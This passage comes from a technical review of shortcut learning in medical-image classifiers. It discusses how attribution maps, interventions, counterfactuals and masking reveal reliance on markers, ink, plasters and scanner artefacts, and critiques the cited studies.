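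The intervention also guards against a fault in the maps, because the change in score doesn't depend on the rule used to compute them. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Sixt and colleagues later found that, in the networks they tested, this rule produces nearly the same map for any class.

The padding was a real influence but not the main one. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured context with the ratio

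μ = average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box / average positive relevance per pixel inside it.

For aeroplanes the network's ratio was low, so most of its evidence came from the aircraft. An audit should therefore report how large an effect is. A border that adds a little to a correct diagnosis may still cause a false positive in a healthy patient whose score is already near the threshold, but this is a different problem from a classifier that detects only the border.

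### Doctors and nurses

In the two PASCAL VOC cases, the researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Selvaraju and colleagues instead changed the training data. They trained a VGG-16 network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a web image search. The network did well on validation images but reached only 82% on a test set in which both professions had equal numbers of men and women.

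Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. A count of the training images then showed that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule based only on gender would have correctly labelled (78% + 93%) / 2 = 85.5% of the training images, but only half of the balanced test set. The network correctly labelled 82% of that test set, so it used much more than gender.

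The researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number per class the same. After retraining, accuracy on the test set rose to 90%.

This result supports the gender explanation but doesn't rule out others. The new pictures also included new clothes, rooms and poses, and some of the improvement may have come from this variety. A second network, trained on the same number of new pictures but with the old gender ratio, would have been a suitable control. As in other tests that retrain the network, the improvement is only indirect evidence about what the original network used.

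### Comparing the task with a sensitive attribute

A source tag is easy to recognise once a map points to it. A patient's sex has no such single place on a radiograph, and a person looking at heat maps may not know what to look for. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, address this with OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), a method that compares three models:

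- the test model, which is the one under audit
- a baseline model for the same diagnosis, trained on data in which the sensitive attribute is balanced
- an attribute model, trained on the balanced data to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every attribution map into regions and ranks them by average attribution. Each model's rank profile is the median rank of each region across all test images. If the test model uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble the sex classifier's more than the baseline explains.

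The measure of this resemblance is a partial correlation. It removes from both profiles whatever a straight-line fit to the baseline profile can predict, then correlates the remainders. In terms of the ordinary correlations r between the test (T), attribute (A) and baseline (B) profiles, this is

ρ = (rTA − rTB · rAB) / √((1 − rTB²) · (1 − rAB²)).

Suppose rTA is 0.6. If rTB is 0.8 and rAB is 0.75, the numerator is 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0, so the baseline accounts for all the resemblance. If rTB is instead 0.5 and rAB is 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.59, so the test model and the sex classifier share something that the baseline lacks.

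Achara and colleagues built strongly skewed training sets to see whether the measure would respond. For pleural effusion on CheXpert radiographs, they used 4,975 images of men without effusion and 4,975 of women with it, but only 25 of men with effusion and 25 of women without it. A parallel task used hair colour and gender in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.92 for the radiographs and between 0.85 and 0.97 for the faces. As the researchers added images from the rare groups, the correlations fell towards zero for the radiographs and below zero for the faces.

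The study also supports the distinction between information that can be decoded from a model's features and information the model relies on. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the internal features of the skewed ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.924, and from those of the balanced model with an AUROC of 0.909. Although sex was almost as decodable from the balanced model, that model relied on it less and was much more accurate on its worst-performing group.

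A high partial correlation can't replace an intervention, because two models can rank the same region highly but use different properties of it. For example, one might use fluid at the bottom of the lung and the other the shadow of the breast in front of it. The significance test also overstates significance. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the correlation is at least as high by chance, which treats neighbouring regions as independent. But Grad-CAM calculates only 7 × 7 values at the end of a ResNet-50, and interpolation spreads them over a finer grid, so neighbours will have similar ranks. Shuffling whole blocks of neighbouring regions would be a stricter test.

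### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR takes the median over all images, which can erase a pattern that appears in only some of them. A paper from the same research group, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026), keeps the images separate and computes two maps for each. The shortcut map shows where the test model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the baseline explains. The task map shows where the test model agrees with the baseline beyond what the attribute model explains.

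The method joins the two maps and groups the results. K-means puts each image into one group, while non-negative matrix factorisation describes each image as a mixture of several patterns. The main experiments used eight groups and tested ResNet-50 with LRP and vision transformers with AttnLRP. The researchers deliberately skewed the training sets of all five datasets: CelebA, CheXpert, bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and images of skin lesions from two sources (ISIC2019).

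They first tested whether the groups help an auditor find errors. They learned the groups and each group's error rate from half of the test images, then used these to rank the other half by risk. A random 20% of the images would contain 20% of the errors. The 20% that the factorisation ranked riskiest contained 57.1% of the transformer's errors on CheXpert and 40.2% of the ResNet's. The lowest figure was 31.5%, for the ResNet on skin lesions.

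This makes the groups useful for deciding which images to look at first, but it's weak evidence that their maps show shortcuts. Errors were concentrated in the combinations of label and attribute that were rare in training, so any grouping that separates these combinations will find errors. Consistent with this, the researchers found more errors in seven of the ten pairs of dataset and network when they grouped images by the regions that lowered the agreement between models instead of those that raised it.

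The maps are also easy to misread because a region's value is the product of two differences from the expected rank, one for each model. If an empty corner ranks as less important than expected for both models, by 1.5 and 2, the product is +3, the same as for a region that ranks as more important by the same amounts. Neither model may therefore have made much use of a corner that looks bright on a shortcut map.

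As a direct test, the researchers also divided each image into 256 cells and covered 32 of them, chosen from the shortcut map, from the task map or at random. The table shows the largest gap in accuracy between any two subgroups, in percentage points, and how much it changed. A negative change means the gap shrank.

| Dataset and network | Gap before | Shortcut cells covered | Task cells covered | Random cells covered |
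|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ResNet | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| CheXpert, transformer | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Lymph nodes, ResNet | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Lymph nodes, transformer | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| Skin lesions, transformer | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

If the shortcut map is right, covering its cells should shrink the gap by more than covering random cells. This was clearly true for the transformer on CheXpert. For the ResNet on the same radiographs, covering random cells shrank the gap just as much. Without that comparison, the reduction of 5.9 points would have looked like a success. On the lymph node images, covering the supposed shortcut made the gap larger. Those images differ between hospitals in staining and scanner colour, which affect the whole image, so there may be no particular region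 to cover. Achara and colleagues give a similar explanation.

### Counterfactual images

Editing a feature out of an image is a better test of whether a classifier relies on it than comparing images that have the feature with images that don't, because those images may also differ in other ways. In the PASCAL VOC study, the deep network recognised more of the horses when a hurdle was in the picture, but this doesn't establish that it relied on hurdles. Horses at hurdles are usually in mid-jump and seen from the front, and the network's maps were bright on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdle. Testing the network on the same jumping horse with and without the hurdle would isolate the hurdle's effect.

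An image altered in this way is called a counterfactual image. One example is the car with the source tag, which was made by hand to test a feature the researchers had already identified. A generative model can also make counterfactuals before anyone has identified a feature to test. It searches for a small, realistic change that would move the classifier's output from "pneumonia" to "healthy", and comparing the two images shows what it changed.

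A counterfactual image has two advantages over an attribution map. Researchers can measure the classifier's output on the new image instead of inferring it from the map's colours. A counterfactual can also show which property of a region matters, for example by making a bone paler without changing its shape.

A single counterfactual can still miss a shortcut. For the toy classifier f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), a generator can raise the score of a film with neither lesion nor marker by adding a lesion. The resulting image appears to show that the classifier is sound, although adding the marker would have raised the score just as much. As with generated reference images, the result also depends on what the generator has learned to associate with the disease.

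For these reasons, the two kinds of counterfactual work best in sequence. Generated images, like attribution maps, help identify candidate shortcuts, and edits that change one named feature then test them. Many generators slightly alter an image even when only reproducing it, so a generated counterfactual should be compared with the generator's reproduction of the image rather than the original.

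### Repairing the data or the model

The most direct fix is to remove the correlation from the training data. Developers can crop out source tags, use the same padding for every class or collect images of the missing combinations, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they added male nurses. In the August 2026 experiments, balancing the training data without changing the number of images reduced the largest accuracy gap on CheXpert from 37 to 10 percentage points for the transformer and from 41 to 12 for the ResNet. On the lymph node images, the ResNet's gap fell only from 40 to 28. Hospitals often lack both the labels for the suspected feature and the images of rare combinations that balancing requires.

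Other methods use maps to change a trained model. OSCAR's maps can supply weights for a network's last feature maps, weakening the regions associated with the sensitive attribute and strengthening those associated with the task. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup. The control applied the same weights in the wrong places.

| Dataset and network | Before | Map-guided weights | Displaced weights |
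|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is impressive, and the control shows that the location of the weights mattered. But the faces in CelebA are aligned, so the hair is always at the top and the chin at the bottom. One fixed set of weights hardly helped on radiographs, where an effusion can lie in different places and signs of sex are spread over the chest. Achara and colleagues also tuned the strength of the weights on part of the balanced test set, and a hospital would need similar data to do the same.

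The later method uses the groups to choose its weights and applies them inside the network in five rounds. On CheXpert, this reduced the transformer's gap from 36.9 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. That is a large improvement without retraining, but balanced training reduced the gap to 10. The control for these experiments was also incomplete. The researchers shuffled the locations only when suppressing shortcut regions alone, while the best results came from strengthening task regions as well.

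Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on a direction in the network's internal features instead of a region of the image. Developers estimate this direction by comparing the network's activations on images with and without the artefact. One version removes the direction when the model is in use. Another adds the artefact's signal to other training images so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. Reveal to Revise makes such corrections part of a cycle of finding a shortcut, locating it, correcting the model and testing again.

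Removing a direction from a network's activations is safe only if that direction doesn't also represent the disease. Suppose a network has two internal features with activations h = (2, 3), where the first represents the disease and the second the tag. If the estimated direction for the tag is v = (0, 1), subtracting the part of h that lies along v leaves (2, 0), which keeps all the evidence for the disease. If the estimate is v = (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because most tagged images also showed the disease, the part along v has length 3.6. Subtracting it leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which removes almost all the evidence for the disease.

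Developers can also penalise any attribution that falls on a marked area during training, as they have done for coloured patches on photographs of skin. However, the penalty acts on the map, and the map can show no attribution in that area while the classifier still uses the shortcut. For example, when the toy classifier is saturated, a penalty on the marker's gradient would be zero, although the marker alone still causes a false positive in a healthy patient.

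A new heat map is therefore not enough to show that a repair worked. The developers should insert the marker again in images not used in the repair and measure the score. They should also repeat the search for other features, because a classifier that can no longer use one shortcut may switch to another. For example, if the source tags had been removed, the horse classifier could still have used the hurdles.

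## Chest radiographs: markers, borders and equipment

A chest radiograph contains information about the hospital as well as the patient. Technicians place a metal laterality marker near the corner, scanners add text, and software crops the film and adjusts its contrast, in ways that differ between hospitals. Other features depend on how ill the patient is. Patients too ill to travel to the radiology department are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, usually in the anteroposterior (AP) projection, with the X-rays passing from front to back. Most others stand for a posteroanterior (PA) film, with the X-rays passing from back to front. Monitor wires and breathing tubes also appear mainly on the films of very sick patients, so a network can predict disease from the wires and tubes without recognising anything in the lungs.

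Chest tubes can be especially misleading because doctors insert them to treat a pneumothorax. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues warn that a network that detects the tube could miss a pneumothorax in emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet.

The problem remains even when a network is used only in the hospital that trained it. Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable films taken on Mount Sinai Hospital's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test films correctly. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners, while the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners, whose files showed air as white instead of black and carried distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the films by hand. Pneumonia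 was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the scanner helps to predict it.

### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect pneumonia on films from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai, or from both. They also tested the networks on films from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, but only 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. The table gives the AUROCs.

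| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their AUROCs were also lower in Indiana than at their own hospital, but not significantly, and the Indiana estimates are imprecise because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia.

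The 0.931 in the last row is higher than the same network's AUROC at either hospital alone. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia films and NIH about 80% of the films without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, with ties counting half, therefore gives an AUROC of about (0.91 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86 without any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. The network trained on both hospitals still did best in Indiana, so pooling the data didn't obviously harm it, but it would be a mistake to expect an AUROC of 0.931 at a new hospital.

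If a network performs worse at another hospital, that doesn't prove it used a shortcut, because the patients and labels also differ. At Mount Sinai, for example, the labelling software counted a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

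| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both hospitals together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal AUROC rose regardless of which hospital had more cases, which is strong evidence that the networks learned to use features that identify the hospital. The decline in Indiana also suggests this, but it is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap.

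The study's activation maps are easy to misread, because they don't explain the pneumonia networks. Zech and colleagues computed them for a separate network that identified the hospital, which was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. On 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 of the map's 49 cells each identified NIH with a probability of at least 95%. The corners contributed most, and maps of single films were bright on the metal marker. (The number of cells overstates how widely the clues were spread, since each cell also receives information from the area around it.)

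The maps therefore show that a marker can reveal which hospital an image came from. The results from the five training sets show that the pneumonia networks used this information, but not which features they identified the hospital from. To connect the two findings, the researchers would have had to change the marker and measure the effect on the pneumonia score.

### COVID-19 detectors and their training data

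DeGrave, Janizek and Lee made this kind of edit in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from positive films in one collection and negative films in another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets, one like those of the published detectors and one whose positive and negative films came from more similar sources.

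| | COVID-19 films | Control films |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 films of 262 patients, from journal figures and websites | 112,120 films of 30,805 patients at NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596 films of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 films of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia |

These are the sizes of the full collections. The researchers kept only PA and upright AP films, and split the data by patient so that no patient appeared in both training and testing.

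The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on Dataset I. The networks had high AUROCs on new films from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means how far the AUROC is above chance (0.5), a fall from 1 to 0.75 would be a loss of half. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on new films from that dataset and poorly on Dataset I. The poor results on Dataset I surprised the researchers, who had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts because its films came from a single region.

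The researchers checked several other explanations. A smaller convolutional network and a logistic regression on fixed image features had the same problem, so network size wasn't the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because the Spanish COVID-19 labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal lungs on a radiograph.

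### What the maps highlighted

DeGrave and colleagues computed maps with expected gradients, using control films from the training data as reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted laterality markers, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In the collection from journal figures, they also highlighted arrows and other annotations. On one COVID-19 film, the bottom corners were brightest, and on another only the diaphragm stood out.

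These references suit the search for shortcuts because they come from a different source than the COVID-19 films. To check how much the choice of references mattered, the researchers recomputed the maps of several films with references from the other dataset and got similar results.

However, they also claim that path methods such as expected gradients provably assign importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. The part about important pixels is too strong, because integrated gradients can assign zero importance to a marker that the score depends on, as happens with min(x1, x2).

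### Changing the marker and the shoulders

The researchers swapped the laterality markers between one COVID-19 film and one control film. They measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Random edits with a larger effect in the same direction |
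|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 film receives the control film's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Control film receives the COVID-19 film's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a control film moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

(The last column follows from the reported p-values, which equal the number of larger random effects plus one, divided by 1,001.)

A change of −5.63 divides the odds by about 280, and a change of +13.85 multiplies them by about a million. Whether the diagnosis changed also depends on the starting odds. If the control film started with odds of one in a million, the new marker would raise its probability of COVID-19 to about 50%. With lower starting odds, the film would still count as negative.

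Because of how patients were positioned, their shoulders tended to lie at the upper edge of COVID-19 films and slightly lower on control films. The maps marked shoulders only on the COVID-19 films. To test whether shoulder position affected the classifier, the researchers moved the shoulders of a control film to the top corners. The score rose, and the map marked the shoulders there too. Moving random patches to the same corners usually had a smaller effect, so the edit alone doesn't explain the result.

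The reported results come from single examples, so they don't show how often a marker changes a diagnosis. Random patches are also an imperfect control for markers, because most don't contain a small, bright letter with sharp edges. Exchanging markers between two control films would test whether the style of the marker matters or whether any new letter changes the network's output.

### The generative check

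DeGrave and colleagues also used CycleGAN, a generative method that learns to turn images of one kind into images of another. One network made control films look like COVID-19 films, and a second did the reverse. Two more networks learned to distinguish real films from generated ones, which trained the first two to produce realistic images. Training also required a film converted to the other kind and back to match the original.

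The generators made the lungs more opaque to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, which makes medical sense. They also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. However, they were trained on the radiographs without the COVID-19 classifiers, so their changes show how the datasets differ rather than what a classifier relies on.

The researchers therefore gave the converted films to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the generators had changed most of the features that the classifiers used. This doesn't follow, because changing a few influential features could have produced the same result. The test also can't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers, since the generators changed both at once.

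The evidence for each suspected feature therefore differs:

| Feature | Marked on the maps | Changed by the generators | Tested by a separate edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laterality markers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shoulder position | Yes | Not reported separately | Yes |
| Image borders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arrows and annotations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diaphragm and heart outline | Yes | Not reported separately | No |
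| Lung opacity | Sometimes | Yes | No |

Only the edits to the markers and shoulders establish that the networks relied on a particular feature, and only for the films tested. The conclusion that the networks relied on features specific to their dataset is based on how much worse they performed on the other dataset, not on the maps.

A network can also perform well on external data by using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the patient's sex and the projection in both datasets, and that the difference in patient positioning also appeared in both. These features could therefore still help a COVID-19 network in a new hospital. From this and the drop in performance on external data, the researchers conclude that only a minority of performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance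 came from the lungs.

### A benchmark with data from many hospitals

Combining data from many hospitals reduces the risk that one hospital supplies all the positive films. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published models on 20,515 examinations from a British national database. They kept films from the Leeds area out of the training data for use as an external test.

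| Test films | AUROC over the ten models | AUROC of the best model in Leeds, XceptionNet |
|---|---|---|
| New films from the national database | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leeds | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 |
| Granada, Spain | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 |

Many of the original publications reported AUROCs above 0.90. The lower results in Granada aren't clear evidence of shortcuts, because the Spanish dataset defined COVID-19 differently. It required a positive test within 24 hours of the film, while the British definition allowed one from 14 days before the film to 28 days after.

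Harkness and colleagues made heat maps for chest radiographs that XceptionNet had correctly labelled as COVID-19. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. A finer gradient method, listed in the methods section as guided backpropagation, also highlighted monitor wires, implanted ports, breathing tubes and annotations. Guided backpropagation can outline sharp edges, such as those of wires and letters, whether or not the network uses them. The researchers didn't test whether removing the devices or annotations changed the network's score, so these features are only possible shortcuts.

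The projection may be another shortcut. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 films were AP, compared with 65% of the others, so about 47% of AP films were positive but only 25% of PA films. XceptionNet produced more false positives on AP films, as expected if it used the projection, though patients who need AP films are also more likely to have other lung diseases. Projection alone would give an AUROC of only (0.83 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.59, so it can't explain the whole result.

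The Granada films are a useful check because they were all PA and came from the same type of scanner. XceptionNet missed 99% of COVID-19 cases with normal-looking lungs, about 94% of mild cases, 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. It therefore responded to something that increased with severity, probably lung disease, although sicker patients may also have had more equipment on their films.

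Cropping films to a rectangle around the lungs removes most markers and borders. When Harkness and colleagues retrained the three best models on cropped films, performance fell in Leeds, while XceptionNet and one other model improved in Granada. The researchers suggest that the models had lost shortcuts that worked in Britain. But the changes were small, and tubes, wires and the heart remained inside the rectangle. The cropped version of XceptionNet also produced more false positives on AP films than the original.

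### Hiding the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, hid the lungs instead. They trained DenseNet-121 networks for five diagnoses on 93,203 films from PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' second set of control films. They trained some networks on full films, some on films with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle, and some on films with everything except the lungs blacked out.

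Networks that never saw the rectangle around the lungs still had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A model using only birth year, sex and projection reached 0.60, so those variables alone probably don't explain the result. Networks trained on full films were better at all five diagnoses when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. With only the precise lung outline visible, they were near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis.

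The comparison understates how much the networks used the lungs. Blacking out everything else produces an image very unlike a normal film, and this alone could disrupt a network. Some evidence of disease, such as an enlarged heart or an effusion, also lies outside the lung outline and can remain visible when only the lungs are hidden. The rectangles hide more of this evidence, so the pneumonia result with rectangles is the stronger sign of a shortcut.

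A radiology resident labelled 75 full and masked films. The films with hidden lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found only two. This supports the view that the networks used something other than the usual signs. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because some of the networks had trained on thousands of masked films.

The networks trained on films without the lungs also did poorly on full films from NIH, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. Sourget and colleagues had expected this, since shortcuts often work in only one dataset. However, the networks could also have done poorly because their training images did not include the lungs.

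### Masks and maps compared

Hiding the lungs tests whether the rest of the film is enough for a prediction, which a map can't show. It can also detect a clue spread over the whole film, such as scanner noise, that wouldn't form a bright spot on a map. If a network trained on films with the lungs hidden does well, the dataset contains a shortcut that a network could learn. If a network trained on full films still does well when the lungs are hidden, that network can use the shortcut.

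Both results are consistent with a network that uses the lungs when they are visible. Like the toy classifier, it may use both the lesion and the marker but need only one of them. Sourget and colleagues found a similar mixture in maps made with SHAP, which estimates how much each image region contributes by covering regions in different combinations. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. A rectangle over the chest would have hidden both, but the map showed the pacemaker as a separate feature to test.

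When the lungs were hidden, the SHAP maps marked areas at the edge of the film where the researchers could see no reason for the prediction. A map can therefore show where a clue is without explaining it, and researchers can't start editing the image until they have an idea of what to change.

Both methods showed a different limit on photographs of the retina. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.68 on full images, 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.44 with a rectangle over the disc. These results look like those of a network without a shortcut, because the disc carried nearly all the information.

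The proportions of the disc matter for diagnosing glaucoma, particularly the size of the central cup relative to the whole disc, but the disc's size alone isn't a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC of the network given only discs rose to 1, so the network was very sensitive to the size of that area. The edit also exposed a ring of tissue around the disc, so it doesn't prove that the network used the size of the disc itself. But a map that marked the disc would look correct whether the network used the cup or the disc's size.

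Similarity between a network's internal features can also be misleading. In the network trained on full retinal images, the features of full images had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those of images without the disc, and 0.69 with those of images showing only the disc. Images without the disc share most of their pixels with full images but lack most of the information about glaucoma.

### Training with lung masks

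Developers can also use lung masks in training to move a network's maps towards the lungs. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (June 2026) trained a second network to distinguish class activation maps from real lung masks. They trained the classifier to predict the diagnosis and to produce maps that the second network would classify as real masks. Developers need the masks and the second network only during training, so the finished classifier is no larger or slower.

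The paper defines framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change. On DenseNet-121, the new training had these effects:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with lung masks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Share of the map outside the lungs | 0.325 | 0.270 |
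| Share of predictions that changed when the film was rotated | 0.118 | 0.098 |

The share of the map outside the lungs is used to measure sensitivity to framing, but the training was designed to lower that share. A lower share shows that the maps changed, not that the border affects the prediction less. Each cell also responds to its surroundings, so the classifier could still use a border while its map lies on the lungs.

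The higher F1 score is also weak evidence of better generalisation, because all the films came from one public collection. To get 5,000 films per diagnosis, the researchers added rotated, flipped, blurred or brightened copies, which made up 3,655 of the viral pneumonia films. The paper describes splitting the films into training and test data after this step, so versions of the same film may have appeared in both.

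A follow-up from August, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), replaces the second network with a simpler penalty, which applies only when more of the map lies outside the lungs than inside. Another penalty discourages the classifier from relying much more on texture, shape or brightness than on the other two. It compares how much the score falls when the researchers blur the lungs, shuffle pieces of them or halve their brightness. On the same collection, the F1 score of DenseNet-121 rose from 0.899 to 0.931, and the share of the map inside the lungs rose from 0.904 to 0.936.

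These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In June, the share inside the lungs after ordinary training was 0.675 for the same network and collection, compared with 0.904 here. If the higher figure is right, the penalty for maps outside the lungs would seldom apply, and the improvement probably came from something else. The papers' tables for the improved DenseNet-121 also show the same predictions for all 1,000 COVID-19 and lung opacity films, although the network was trained differently in each paper. Such a match is unlikely, so at least one table may contain an error.

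Batchuluun and colleagues acknowledge that the masks outline the lungs rather than the disease, and that the maps sometimes highlight too small an area. Neither paper reports whether changing a border or marker affects the score less after the new training.

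## Skin, tissue and brain images: patches, ink and backgrounds

Surgical ink and coloured plasters in skin photographs are as easy to recognise on a heat map as the laterality marker on a chest X-ray. But networks can also classify skin images with the lesion hidden, and the clues they use are much harder to identify. In stained tissue and brain scans, the clue may be a shade or texture that covers the whole image, so there is no object for a heat map to highlight.

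### Surgical ink beside moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it, so ink may be more common in photographs of melanomas than of benign moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the images to remove the ink.

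| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly cleared | False positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped away | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

(The false positives follow from the percentages.)

Comparing each lesion with and without ink is close to an ideal intervention test, because the lesion serves as its own control. The ink raised the melanoma scores and caused 41 more false positives among 107 moles.

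The AUROC fell by less than 0.05 because it compares inked melanomas only with inked moles. Suppose a mole scores 0.20 and a melanoma 0.55, and ink adds 0.40 to both. The melanoma still ranks higher, at 0.95 against 0.60, but the mole's score now exceeds a threshold of 0.5. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, the inked mole would rank above the melanoma without ink.

Cropping gave better results than leaving the ink off, so it must have done more than remove the ink. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the frame. Comparing inked images with cropped ones therefore overstates the effect of the ink.

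Plain gradient maps linked the ink to the false positives, but the paired photographs are stronger evidence. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training data. Counting the inked images in each class could confirm this.

### Coloured plasters in the ISIC collection

In a large set of images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half of the benign images contain a coloured plaster and none of the malignant ones do. A network that learned to associate plasters with benign images could miss a melanoma photographed next to one. In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues tried to prevent this with contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which trains a network to give the plasters no attribution.

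Contextual decomposition splits the class score into β, the part due to a chosen group of pixels, and γ, the rest. It calculates both parts layer by layer during the forward pass. For example, if the malignancy score is 2 · lesion − 3 · plaster and both features have a value of 1, then β for the plaster is −3 and γ is 2. CDEP minimises

prediction error + λ · sum of |β − target|,

where the target for a plaster is 0 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The full method first applies a softmax to the decomposed scores.) Penalising gradients instead would require gradients of gradients, which take more memory and computation.

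To find the plasters, the researchers divided each image into areas of similar colour and selected those that differed substantially from a typical "caucasian skin tone". This saved them from outlining thousands of plasters by hand, but on darker skin this rule could select the skin itself.

They then trained the last layers of a VGG-16 network on a set with 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images.

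| Training | AUROC, no plasters in test images | F1, no plasters | AUROC, all test images | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without plaster images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

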